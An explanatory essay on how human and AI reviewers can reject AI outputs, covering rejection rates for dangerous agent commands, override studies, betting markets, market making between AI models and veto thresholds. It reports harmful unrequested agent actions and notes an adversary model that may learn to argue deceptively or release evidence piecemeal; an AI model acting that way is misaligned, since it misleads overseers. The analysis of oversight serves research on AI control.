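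The 3% rejection rate among ordinary users is a rough estimate of $f$ for people, although the testers were different people. With $h$ at 13.6% and $f$ at 3%, a rejection multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by about 4.5. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people would reject about 220 safe commands for every dangerous one they reject. A binding veto is still worth having if a dangerous command does more than 220 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one, which may well be true of a command that wipes a company's database. But the veto would miss 86% of the dangerous commands.

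Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. All of these results also come from a company explaining a change to its own product.

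### Hiring managers who overrule a test

The planted commands were obviously dangerous, but in most jobs nobody can say for certain which recommendations are bad. Economists therefore compare the results when people follow an algorithm with the results when they overrule it.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm rated each of them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but did not have to follow them. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone ahead of an applicant with a better rating, then divided the total by the maximum possible.

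Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of four greens, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, the maximum, so the exception rate is 40%. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%.

The companies' main worry was staff turnover, since the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer. But among the 445 managers who used it, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

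The study was observational, and its data didn't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants had turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Those passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no sign that managers were trading long service for faster work. In the companies that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

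### Bail judges

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

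It is hard to tell whether those decisions were right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. An overseer has the same problem with a binding veto. If a reviewer blocks a reply, no customer acts on it, so the overseer never sees what would have happened.

Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their results show roughly how that whole group would behave. The researchers used the pattern across all the judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released the whole group.

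They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate merely for being more lenient. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random, so an observer could learn nothing useful from their disagreement with the algorithm.

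The successful judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

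Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would require identifying them, which is hard. The best judges had about as much experience as the others, and the only notable difference in background was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on, even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each. To find its best reviewer, a shop would need many replies whose quality it could check.

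Bail decisions also suit an algorithm unusually well. By law, judges must consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicts. A reviewer of written replies has to consider accuracy, tone and much else, so an override that looks wrong on one measure may be right on another.

### Call workers and faulty scores

People's rejections may be more valuable when a system malfunctions. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need investigation. An algorithm gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the researchers could later work out the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's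 approval to override it.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, adds that after the algorithm came into use, a larger share of the families selected for investigation later received services. It concludes that people and the algorithm did better together than either would alone. A before-and-after comparison can't show that, because it includes no period when the algorithm made the decisions alone.

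The summary also distinguishes errors of commission, where a worker acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A reject button does little to prevent errors of omission, because there may be nothing on the screen to reject.

The child welfare result is consistent with the other two, because it shows that workers noticed some faulty scores but not that their overrides were right on average. The call workers could compare a score with what the caller had told them, and the best bail judges also seemed to use information that the algorithm did not have. The shop's reviewer has a similar advantage if she has read the returns policy and the assistant has not.

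### Choosing, rejecting and rating

How an overseer words a question may also affect which outputs people reject. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked people to decide a custody case between two parents. One was average in every respect. The other had strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as a lot of work travel.

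When Shafir asked people which parent should get custody, 64% chose the parent with the mixed record. When he asked another group which parent they would deny custody, 55% named the same one. If people simply rejected the parent they would not choose, these figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir suggested that people look for advantages when they choose and for drawbacks when they reject, so someone with plenty of both stands out in both cases.

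Shafir's finding has not held up well. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated his eight problems with 1,026 people. Two produced effects like the original ones, two produced the opposite and four produced none. The average effect was almost exactly zero. If the finding were generally true, a shop could learn about hidden faults by asking "Which reply should we not send?" as well as "Which is best?"

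Both of Shafir's questions also ask for a comparison, so someone who denies custody to one parent hasn't said that either is unfit.

There is stronger evidence that people judge outputs differently when they rate them one at a time than when they compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and direct comparisons of the same AI responses. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the comparisons in about 60% of cases, for both human and AI annotators. Tied ratings may explain part of this, since NVIDIA's annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally. But people also seemed to apply different standards. They rated denser responses higher, yet favoured accuracy when comparing two responses.

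The format also affected which model looked better. Models trained on comparisons beat models trained on ratings when judges compared answers, but not when judges rated them. An overseer who rejects every response below a certain rating may therefore discard some that reviewers would have preferred in a direct comparison.

### Reading polite complaints

Users rarely press dislike buttons and may often object in words instead. A person or program then has to work out what they meant. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B write 6,506 user reactions of nine kinds, then label each as approval, rejection or unclear. It wrongly labelled about half of the polite complaints as approval, along with half of the sarcastic remarks, a quarter of the reactions in which a user settled for a poor result, and 16% of the messages that warmly thanked an assistant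 for a failed attempt. Because the model invented all the reactions, the error rates for real users may differ.

A few such mistakes can ruin a model that learns from them. Kongsilp gave a small shopping assistant 30 tasks a day and trained it each night on the attempts that a separate program judged to have pleased a simulated user, based on the user's reactions. In one experiment, three of five copies of the assistant almost stopped buying anything after the first night. Each had learned from one to three failures that the program had mistaken for successes. In one of these failures, the assistant had bought nothing, and the user had written "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving.

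Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and ignores the reaction if she hasn't. On reactions from the earlier experiment, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. For two weeks, four of five copies of the assistant using this version did nearly as well as copies that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 they had lost most of their progress, which Kongsilp attributes to having too few examples to learn from.

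Reading a user's reactions carefully doesn't help if the user is mistaken about the result. In a customer service test, simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had correctly changed their booking or order. The program read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A customer who receives the 45-day reply about her kettle may also sincerely thank the shop's assistant.

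## Could reviewers bet against an AI output?

Betting against an output is a way to reject it, like clicking a reject button, but the reviewer loses money if the output turns out to be fine. The size of her bet also gives some idea of how sure she is.

### A contract on one reply

Suppose the shop opens a market on whether the 45-day reply is faulty. A "yes" contract pays one dollar if a checker later finds the reply faulty, and a "no" contract pays one dollar if the checker finds it sound. If "yes" costs 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance of a fault at roughly 30%. A reviewer who is 90% sure of a fault expects the "yes" contract to pay 90 cents on average, for a profit of 60 cents.

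Unlike a short seller, the pessimist doesn't have to borrow anything. Exactly one of the two contracts pays out, so a "yes" and a "no" together are always worth one dollar. When one person will pay 30 cents for "yes" and another 70 cents for "no", the shop can sell them a new pair and use their dollar to pay the winner. The pessimist can lose at most her 30 cents, whereas a short seller's losses have no limit.

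A reviewer who put the chance of a fault at 35% would also buy at this price, but she would expect to make only 5 cents, so she has less reason to stake much. Under the Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, a bettor stakes a share $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of her money, where $p$ is her own probability and $m$ is the price. That comes to 86% for the reviewer who is 90% sure and 7% for the one who is 35% sure. Real stakes also depend on wealth and willingness to take risks, so a small bet may come from a confident reviewer with little to spend.

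Few people will want to trade on one reply about a kettle, so a reviewer may find nobody to bet with. *Predicting replicability*, which analyses markets on whether scientific findings hold up, describes a solution. A program called an automated market maker always offers a price, and each trade moves it. With the logarithmic rule those markets used, a reviewer who moves the probability of a fault from $p_0$ to $p_1$ receives

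$$b\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} \text{ if the reply is faulty}, \qquad b\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \text{ if it is sound}.$$

If $b$ is one dollar and she moves the price from 30% to 90%, she gains $1.10 if the reply is faulty and loses $1.95 if it is sound. If she is 90% confident that it is faulty, her expected profit is 79 cents. It would be 57 cents if she stopped at 60% and 65 cents if she went on to 99%, so she does best by moving the price to match her belief. The shop pays for this service, but with a starting price of 30% it can lose at most $1.20 on one reply, however many people trade.

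### How a correction can wipe out a pessimist's profit

The main obstacle is that a bet may prompt the overseer to fix the problem the reviewer is betting on. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) analyse this effect for short sellers in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* and suggest that it also applies to prediction markets.

On 20 November 2000, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Coca-Cola was in talks to buy the food company Quaker Oats. Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% that day and 2% the next. The board then rejected the deal, possibly because of the fall, and the shares rose 8% the following day. Someone who thought the deal was bad and shorted the shares at the end of the first day, at 92% of their original price, would have had to buy them back at about 97%, losing money because the board agreed with her.

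Hewlett-Packard's shares fell 19% in September 2001, when it announced that it would buy Compaq with its board's unanimous support. They rose 17% after Walter Hewlett, a board member who had voted for the deal, came out against it. Edmans and colleagues think traders would have sold less if they had expected the reversal. Pessimists lost money in both cases, but neither case shows pessimists choosing not to trade to avoid a loss. The traders who sold may have expected the deals to go ahead, and nobody can directly observe the pessimists who didn't trade.

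The paper's model shows when silence is the better choice. A manager runs a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. She can't tell which, but she cuts the project back if she sees enough selling. A speculator who knows whether the project is good may or may not be in the market. As in Diamond and Verrecchia's model, dealers set the price at the share's expected value. If there is an even chance that the speculator is present, dealers who see moderate selling put the chance that the project is bad at two thirds.

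Suppose the share is worth $10 if the project is good and $4 if it is bad. Cutting back a bad project raises the share's value, and cutting back a good one lowers it by the same amount. The table shows what happens to a speculator who knows the project is bad and shorts the share. It ignores trading costs and the cost of changing the project.

| What the manager does | Value if good | Value if bad | Price after moderate selling | Short seller's result |
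|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | $10 | $4 | $6.00 | Gains $2.00 |
| Cuts back, which changes the value by $2 | $8 | $6 | $6.67 | Gains $0.67 |
| Cuts back, which changes the value by $4 | $6 | $8 | $7.33 | Loses $0.67 |

In general, if $\lambda$ is the chance that the speculator is present, $R_H$ and $R_L$ are the share's values without a cutback, and $x$ is the change that a cutback makes, her profit is

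$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2-\lambda}\,(R_H - R_L - 2x).$$

The dealers expect the cutback and account for it in the price. The speculator still earns less, because she profits from knowing whether the project is good or bad, and that difference has less effect on the share's value after a cutback. If the cutback is strong enough to make the bad project's share worth more than the good project's, she loses money even if trading is free.

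By contrast, a speculator with good news benefits from the manager's response, because her buying encourages the manager to expand a good project, which makes her shares worth more. Bad news therefore reaches the price more slowly than good news. The dealers can't fully correct for this, since they can't tell whether a speculator is keeping bad news to herself or there is no speculator. Edmans and colleagues still find that the company does better by learning from the market than by ignoring it.

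Their result depends on the manager trying to help. If bad news makes lenders or customers abandon the company, the share price falls further and the short seller earns more.

### Bets on withdrawn replies

A contract on an AI output can avoid part of this problem by paying out on whether the output was faulty as written. Coca-Cola's shares were worth more after the board changed course, but the assistant's 45-day reply was wrong when it was written, whatever the shop does next. The contract can still be settled after the shop withdraws the reply, provided that someone checks whether it was faulty, which the shop then has little reason to do.

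If the shop withdraws the reply, cancels the bets and refunds the stakes, the reviewer who expected to make 60 cents makes nothing. She would have done better to say nothing, or to bet so little that the shop kept using the reply. Edmans and colleagues report that in a later model, where speculators could choose how much to sell, those with bad news sold less instead of staying out.

Suppose the shop audits a random tenth of the replies it withdraws, settles the bets on those and refunds the rest. The reviewer's expected gain is then $0.1 \times 60 = 6$ cents, which barely covers her time if reading the reply and the policy takes 5 cents' worth of it. The shop could restore the expected gain to 60 cents by multiplying gains and losses by ten on the replies it audits. She would then gain $7 if she was right and lose $3 if she was wrong, which may deter reviewers who would be happy to risk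 30 cents.

Random audits also tell the shop how many of its rejections were mistakes, which the researchers who studied bail judges could only estimate.

Science offers a precedent for settling bets by random audit. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) describes a project in which people bet on whether 3,000 claims from social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. A separate team planned to test about 200 of the claims, chosen at random.

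### Markets that decide what happens

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem in work on decision markets. Experts predict what would happen under each of several options, and a decision-maker uses the predictions to choose one. The predictions about the other options are never tested.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. Traders put the chance at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she is honest, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the prediction for B. If she pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and she gets paid for improving the prediction for A.

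In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can fully prevent this kind of manipulation. Chen and colleagues extended the result, showing that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision-maker gives each one some chance of being chosen. She can then divide the usual payment for a prediction by the probability of the option she chose. If she chooses an option one time in 50, predictions about it earn 50 times as much when it is chosen, so an expert has no reason to steer her towards it or away from it.

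Running rejected options at random is expensive when an option is dangerous. Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that would wipe a database, at a cost of $100,000, and reviewers bet against it. If the overseer still runs 1% of such commands to give reviewers a reason to bet honestly, she loses an average of $1,000 for each command they rightly reject. Running one in 100,000 cuts the average loss to a dollar, but a 70-cent prize then has to become $70,000, and a 30-cent loss $30,000. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of running an option approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities make the experts' rewards vary enormously.

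An audit avoids the danger if it can reveal the fault without anyone using the output. The shop can look up its returns policy, and a programmer can run a suspicious command on a copy of the database. Audits are less useful if the fault appears only when people use the output, as when a technically correct reply confuses customers.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and proposes making two or more predictors compete instead. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Without competition, a predictor can sometimes score better by lying. Suppose two options have true success rates of 50% and 25%, and a lone predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest and the decision-maker picks the better option, it scores −0.69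 on average. If it claims that the better option has a success rate of only 20%, the decision-maker picks the other, whose result is easier to predict, and the predictor's average score rises to −0.56.

Two honest predictors score zero whichever option the decision-maker picks. If only one gives the false 20% figure, the decision-maker believes the more favourable report and still picks the better option, and the predictor who lied scores −0.22. If both lie, either can raise its score by telling the truth instead.

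Hudson's main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. That may be roughly right for two copies of a capable AI system, but an overseer consults several reviewers because some know things that others don't. Hudson also tested the idea by training models in a toy environment, where competition made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had learned.

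### Who settles the bet

An overseer can easily look up a returns limit, but may have to ask a panel whether a reply that gives medical advice or tries to comfort someone was faulty. Reviewers will then bet on the panel's verdict. Suppose the panel misses half of all faults but never condemns a sound reply. A reviewer who is 90% sure of a fault should pay no more than 45 cents for a "yes" contract that pays $1 if the panel finds one. The price is still useful, but it measures the chance that the panel will object, and reviewers earn nothing for spotting faults that the panel always misses.

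An overseer without a panel could compare reviewers' reports with one another, a method called peer prediction. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes this for blockchains, which are shared records that many computers check. Paying reviewers based on each other's reports makes the most sense when the other reviewers have done the work. If nine of the shop's ten reviewers haven't read the policy, the tenth may earn more by agreeing with them.

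Disputes over some faults can be settled almost automatically. *TAO* (2025) presents a system for checking that a company ran the AI model it promised to run. A result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If someone does, the system narrows the disagreement to a single step of the calculation and checks that step, and the loser pays a penalty. Different computers can get slightly different numbers even when they run the model as promised, so the check allows small discrepancies. In tests with 1,000 inputs, it never raised a dispute against an honest calculation. But the system doesn't check whether the model's answer is right, so it wouldn't catch a model that ran as promised and wrongly told a customer that she has 45 days.

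### Manipulation and planted faults

An uninformed trader can also exploit an overseer who reacts to bets. Edmans and colleagues describe earlier work by Goldstein and Guembel in which an uninformed speculator shorts a company's shares, the price falls, the manager cancels a good project, and the speculator profits from the damage. At the shop, a troublemaker could buy "yes" contracts on a correct reply until the shop withdrew it. If the shop treated its own withdrawal as proof of a fault, a contract she bought for 30 cents would pay her a dollar.

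Refunding the stakes removes that profit, but it also lets her block a good reply at no cost. If one in ten withdrawn replies is audited, blocking a good reply costs her an average of 3 cents per contract, or 30 cents if the shop multiplies gains and losses by ten, and a rival business might gladly pay that.

Someone who can alter the output has a better opportunity to profit. If an employee can slip a wrong limit into the assistant's instructions, she can buy "yes" contracts at 30 cents, cause the fault and make 70 cents on each. She could also buy "no" contracts at 70 cents, repair a reply that was probably wrong and make 30 cents on each, so traders can sometimes profit from useful work. The overseer can reduce the danger by locking the text of a reply before trading opens and barring anyone who influences the assistant from betting on it. But this ban would exclude the people who maintain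 the assistant, who may know its faults best.

### Paying for errors instead

Many software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. In science, the ERROR project at the University of Bern pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers, and pays more for serious ones. A bounty rewards the finder once someone confirms the error. Correcting the error doesn't reduce the reward, so bounties avoid the problem that cost Coca-Cola's short sellers money.

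A plain bounty costs the reviewer nothing if she is wrong, so it can attract careless reports, and somebody has to check each one. The overseer can discourage these by asking for a deposit, which the reviewer forfeits if the reply is sound. A 70-cent reward with a 30-cent deposit has the same payoffs as a "yes" contract bought at 30 cents, so reporting is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance of a fault is above 30%. Unlike in a market, the overseer fixes the terms, so no price combines the estimates of several reviewers, and nobody earns anything by showing that a suspicious reply is correct.

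Bounties and bets both pay poorly when faults are rare. *opML* (2024), which proposes a challenge system similar to TAO's, describes a "verifier's dilemma" in which checking is pointless if nobody cheats, but people have a reason to cheat if nobody checks. Reviewers have the same reason to stop reading an AI assistant's replies, even though the assistant may not be trying to cheat. If one reply in 100 is faulty and the bounty is 70 cents, reading a reply earns an average of 0.7 cents, well below the 5 cents the reviewer's time is worth.

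*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) addresses this in a system for verifying how a company trained a model. The company plants flags in the training record, and checkers get paid for each flag they find. If the shop planted errors in 100 of every 1,000 replies, reviewers who caught everything would earn about 7.6 cents per reply, or $76 per 1,000. They would also find about nine real faults, at a cost of roughly $8.50 each. The shop would have to make sure that no planted error reached a customer.

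### How little has been tested

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which people bet real money against AI outputs that an overseer could then withdraw. The closest evidence comes from scientists betting on experiments and from AI models betting with pretend money.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 published findings would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two picked at random from the other 17. To encourage traders to bet according to their true beliefs, the researchers scaled the payoffs by the inverse of each experiment's chance of selection, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

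The traders identified many of the weak findings. Ten of the 12 findings with the highest prices held up, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. But the researchers had also surveyed the participants beforehand, and their average estimate correlated with the results almost as well as the market price did (0.48 compared with 0.51). The market had smaller average errors, though on another standard measure of accuracy the difference could easily have been chance. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll may be good enough, since it takes fewer resources. An overseer should therefore try asking reviewers how likely a reply is to be wrong before building a market.

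Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had AI models bet on other models' answers. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others predicted whether each answer was correct and, in one version of the test, staked between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds. They were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. However, their larger bets were more accurate:

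| Coins staked | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Part of this pattern may come from practice. Each model began with a million coins for the 150 predictions in the first round, so it could bet at most 6,667 on average. By the fourth round, it had several times as many coins and had seen three rounds of results, so average accuracy had risen from 75% to 87%. The largest bets were still 12 percentage points more accurate than the fourth-round average, so bet size probably did partly reflect confidence. Todasco compared bets only with plain yes-or-no predictions. Asking the models for a percentage might have worked as well as betting, since it worked nearly as well with the scientists.

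*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) takes up the related problem of using wagers to combine several models' predictions.

### Market making between AI models

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a market in which AI models trade on a person's opinion. One model is trained to predict a human judge's final opinion on a question. A second model, the adversary, is trained to find arguments that move this prediction as far as possible. They repeat the exchange until the prediction stops changing.

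Suppose the predictor gives an 80% chance that the judge will call the 45-day reply correct. The adversary then presents the shop's policy, the prediction drops to 2%, and no further argument changes it. After enough training, the predictor should start near 2%, because it has learned which objections the adversary could raise. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

The adversary argues the pessimistic side whenever the predictor is too optimistic, and its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the reply, so a correction can't eliminate that reward. However, Hubinger acknowledges that the judge may find a false argument more persuasive than a true one. The adversary must also optimize only for its next move, since one that planned ahead could get more reward by releasing its evidence in small pieces. Hubinger called for experiments.

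*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) built a small version without the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test, also without training. The same model played both roles for at most ten predictions, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the last prediction with that of the first. Across five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points. GPT and Llama models gained less, and both became slightly less accurate on one set of questions about justice.

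Even the Qwen result is weak evidence for markets. The later predictions came after more reasoning than the first, which might have helped even without an adversary. Gho and colleagues used only questions with known answers and assumed that both models took part in good faith. They warn that an adversary whose goal is to move the prediction as far as possible may learn to argue deceptively.

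## How many objections should stop an output?

An overseer who collects objections, whether as clicks, written flags or bets, has to decide how many should block an output. If one is enough, every reviewer has a binding veto. At the other extreme, one reviewer's approval is enough to release an output, however many others object.

### When two reviewers disagree

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared these extremes for organisations that choose projects and sometimes misjudge them. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two bureaus approve it. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects independently and one approval is enough. A polyarchy therefore gives both good and bad projects a second chance after one reviewer turns them down.

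If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability $p$, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability $p^2$, and a polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability $p(2-p)$. The difference, $2p(1-p)$, is the probability that the reviewers disagree, so the choice between the rules only determines whether projects with mixed reviews are accepted.

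Suppose the shop has two reviewers, who each approve 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 200 of them bad, they will disagree about 144 good replies and 84 bad ones. The shop should send these replies if a bad reply does less than 1.7 times as much harm as withholding a good one, since $144/84 \approx 1.7$, and block them if it does more.

### Five reviewers

With five such reviewers, the shop can choose among five rules. For the table, we assume that the reviewers judge independently and that each looks at every reply.

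| Objections needed to block | Good replies that pass | Bad replies that pass | Good replies blocked, out of 800 | Bad replies sent, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 0.2% | 328 | 0.5 |
| Two | 92% | 3% | 65 | 6 |
| Three (majority) | 99% | 16% | 7 | 33 |
| Four | Nearly all | 47% | 0.4 | 94 |
| Five (one approval is enough) | Nearly all | 83% | 0.01 | 166 |

A single veto stops almost every bad reply but also blocks 41% of the good ones, because the chance that all five reviewers approve a good reply is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Requiring two objections instead of one saves 262 good replies and lets through about six more bad ones.

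Real reviewers may be much less accurate. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and ordinary users of Claude Code approved 97% of commands overall. If five independent reviewers each approved 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones, a rule that one veto blocks a command would still let through 47% of the dangerous ones and block 14% of the safe ones.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that any rule about approvals has an equivalent rule about vetoes. Requiring everyone's approval, for example, is the same as letting anyone veto. But the rules are equivalent only if everyone responds. Suppose each of the five reviewers looks at a random half of the replies. If a reply needs all five approvals, only 2% of good replies go out. If a reply goes out unless somebody objects, 77% of good replies and 12% of bad ones go out.

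If one objection is enough to block a reply, having reviewers check it one after another saves work, because the shop can stop at the first objection. It would need an average of 3.6 reviews per reply instead of five.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

The best threshold depends on how likely a reply is to be bad after a given number of objections. If a share $b$ of replies are bad and $m$ of the five reviewers object, the odds are

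$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.1}\right)^{m} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.9}\right)^{5-m}.$$

Each objection multiplies the odds that a reply is bad by seven, and each approval divides them by three. When 20% of replies are bad, a reply with one objection and four approvals has a 2% chance of being bad. The chance is 31% with two objections and three approvals, and about 90% with three objections and two approvals.

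A single veto is therefore the best rule only if sending a bad reply does more than 46 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If it does between 2.2 and 46 times as much harm, the shop should require two objections, and if it does between 0.1 and 2.2 times as much, a majority. A reply that misstates the returns limit might call for two objections, while a command that deletes a company's records could easily justify a single veto.

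These cut-offs rise as the AI system improves. If 1% of replies were bad, nearly all lone objections would be mistakes, so letting one objection stop a reply would make sense only if a bad reply did more than about 1,150 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), works out the best approval threshold for a committee of any size. Majority rule is best if members make both kinds of error equally often and the expected gain from good projects equals the expected loss from bad ones. When the committee grows, the number of approvals required should grow, but by less than the number of new members. A shop that went from five reviewers to ten and still let any one of them block a reply would send only 35% of its good replies.

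Reviewers may also adjust their standards to suit the rule. In Sah and Stiglitz's first paper, reviewers set a lower bar when everyone must approve, because each knows that others will also check. This is efficient in their model, where reviewers choose their standards to get the best results, but in a real office a reviewer might just skim the reply and rely on her colleagues.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

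The five-reviewer figures look good partly because the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose a fifth of the bad replies contain an error that none of the reviewers would recognise, such as a change of policy nobody has told them about. They all approve those replies, and each independently approves 12.5% of the other bad ones, so each still approves 30% of bad replies overall. If a single veto is enough to stop a reply, 20% of bad replies now get through instead of 0.2%. Under majority rule 21% get through, so the single-veto rule has lost most of its advantage.

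Shared mistakes about good replies have a different effect. If all five reviewers object to the same 10% of good replies, a single-veto rule blocks 10% of them, compared with 41% if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. But majority rule also blocks 10%, compared with 1%.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives some evidence of shared mistakes. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic system let through. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to reject these as any other dangerous command. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. Five copies of one AI model might share even more mistakes, so an overseer who uses them as reviewers should measure how often they miss the same faults before counting them as five opinions.

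Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, describes an experiment on groups with some biased voters, in which majority decisions could be worse than individual ones. Telling voters which choices were popular helped when a minority were biased but hurt when a majority were. The best protection is probably to pick reviewers who know different things, so a second reviewer who has read the returns policy would help the shop more than four more who have not.

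### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the introduction of rabbits to Australia to show how groups of well-meaning people can do harm when any member can act alone. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one of them had to think it was a good idea for it to happen.

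In their model, each person estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. If any of five people can go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 58%. The risk rises even though nobody is biased or selfish, because the outcome depends on the highest of the five estimates, which is usually too high.

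The same thing happens in reverse when anyone can block an action. In a Norse myth cited by Bostrom and colleagues, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays. If sending a reply has a true value of +1 and any of five reviewers can veto it, they will block it 58% of the time, compared with 3% under majority rule.

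Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their information before deciding, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can ask what it would mean if she were the only one who wanted to act. When typical actions have values spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if two people can act, and above 1 if four can. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the problem depends on people failing to make this adjustment.

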